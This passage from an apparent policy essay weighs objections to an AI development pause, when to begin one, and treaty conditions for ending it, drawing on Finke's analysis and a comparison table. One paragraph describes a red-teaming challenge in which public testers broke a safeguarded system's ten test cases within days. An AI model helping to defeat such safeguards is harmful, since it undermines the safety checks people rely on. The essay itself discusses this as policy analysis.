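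A lobbyist can campaign for B and still tell anyone who asks that A would be better. This gives legislators accurate information about what experts want, but the lobbyist may lose some influence over B. In the worked example, that loss would have to be large to outweigh a modest gain for A.

### The fear that a pause would do harm

Other people oppose a pause because they think it would increase the danger. Researchers make AI safer partly by building a system and fixing what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them with only old models to work on. Less careful developers in other countries would carry on. Chips would also keep improving, so companies could make a sudden leap when the pause ended.

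The longer the pause, the larger that leap. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by about a third in one year and to 16 times as much in ten. The objection is much stronger against a ten-year pause that ends overnight than against a one-year pause. It is also stronger against a short pause if companies keep buying chips while they wait. Governments could reduce the leap by limiting chip purchases or lifting the pause in stages.

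The worry that a pause would leave researchers with only old models to study was more convincing in 2023. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He wrote this in support of pacing, but it also weakens the case against a pause, because researchers with that much left to learn from current models can do without stronger ones for a while.

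A further objection is that a ban could leave governments in charge of superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball, as reported by the Marketing AI Institute, doubts that anyone can prove superintelligence safe without first building it, and expects that a ban would end with a group of governments, which already have armies and police, building it themselves. This is a serious problem for a long worldwide ban, especially one that requires inspectors to search for small groups of chips, but it matters much less for a six-month halt at a handful of companies.

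Supporters of a pause also have to consider how legislators might change it. The 8% chance of passage in the worked example assumes that A passes as written. Suppose that in half of those cases Congress would instead pass a distorted version, which exempts the military or lets a less careful rival take the lead, and that this version would increase the risk by a fifth. The expected reduction in risk would then fall from 4% to 1.2%, below B's 3%. Advocates of A therefore need to work out which compromises would make the bill worse than nothing, and be ready to oppose it if Congress adds them.

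### Now or at the last moment

People who agree that a pause will be necessary at some point still disagree about when. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That objection covers only laboratory research. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that society also needs longer to prepare, and that superintelligence should take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a single year.

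People who favor a later pause want to have the strongest possible models to study during it. They also fear that the public will allow only one pause, and that pausing early would waste that chance. Others answer that nobody knows when the last safe moment to stop will be, and that stopping takes a long time to arrange.

Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between one and four years from now, and that an international pause takes two years to negotiate and set up. Governments that start today have a two in three chance of finishing in time. If they wait a year, the chance falls to one in three. If they wait for an unmistakable sign that comes six months before the danger, they will be too late. But if the pause took only a month to arrange, they could safely wait for the sign, and researchers would have better models to study by then.

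In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models almost immediately, and it could probably order American companies to stop training nearly as fast. An agreement with China would take far longer, so even people who would put off a national pause have reason to start working on an international one now.

Advocates of an early pause also expect it to make a later one easier. Officials would have rules and equipment ready, and voters would have seen that governments can stop AI companies. The Covid pandemic gives reason not to rely on this. Governments learned how to develop vaccines quickly, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and the opposition had years to organise. However, a halt in AI training would close no schools, and most people other than investors would hardly notice it.

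The record in biology is more encouraging. The epidemics that scientists feared in 1974 never came, but when Paul Berg and David Baltimore called for restraint again in 2015, this time over embryo editing, other scientists listened. A false alarm evidently does not always make people unwilling to stop again. It probably helped that the first halt was short and ended on schedule.

### When the halt ends

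Companies and governments asked to stop will want to know for how long. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. The lack of such conditions is less of a problem for a ban on biological weapons, which few people want to lift. An AI pause holds back something valuable, so its supporters have to explain how people will eventually get the benefits.

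Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends an agreement for good, from a relaxation condition, which loosens its limits. For example, governments could raise the amount of computing power allowed in a training run, study the resulting models, and decide whether to raise it again. This partly answers Ball, since nobody would have to prove superintelligence safe in a single step. But gradual relaxation works only if studying the models at each stage reveals the problems that would arise at the next.

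A good condition should follow the real level of risk, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign, and preferably have worked before. Finke rates the options as follows:

| What would loosen or end the limits | Follows the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
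| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety tracks the risk most closely, but it is hard to measure with a test that nobody can game. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. They often got harmful answers, but no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted its pause too early. Counting incidents has a different weakness, because anyone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident.

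The condition each party sets for ending a pause also shows whether they stopped for the same reason. Two governments can enter a pause with different fears, but they may struggle to agree on when to end it. A government that fears losing control of its own models will want better alignment before it resumes. One that fears a surprise attack by its rival may care more about inspections, and one that fears unemployment will want neither. An advocate who can't say what would end the pause probably hasn't explained the danger precisely enough for others to check it. Even the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for broad scientific consensus, doesn't specify which scientists count or how many may dissent.

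Finke recommends imposing limits at once for five years and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. During those five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, under which governments promised research first and cuts later, but it puts the limits first.

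A country could withdraw from the agreement after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to respond before that country could use them. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction got faster.

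The five-year limit makes the agreement easier to sign, but also easier to escape. A government that wants to race again only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Companies that see this coming will stockpile chips in the fifth year. If the limits stayed in place until every party agreed to lift them, any country that benefited from the freeze could prolong it long after the danger had passed. The country in the lead would have the most reason to do that, so China would probably insist on an end date. The United States would then have to decide whether it could accept one.
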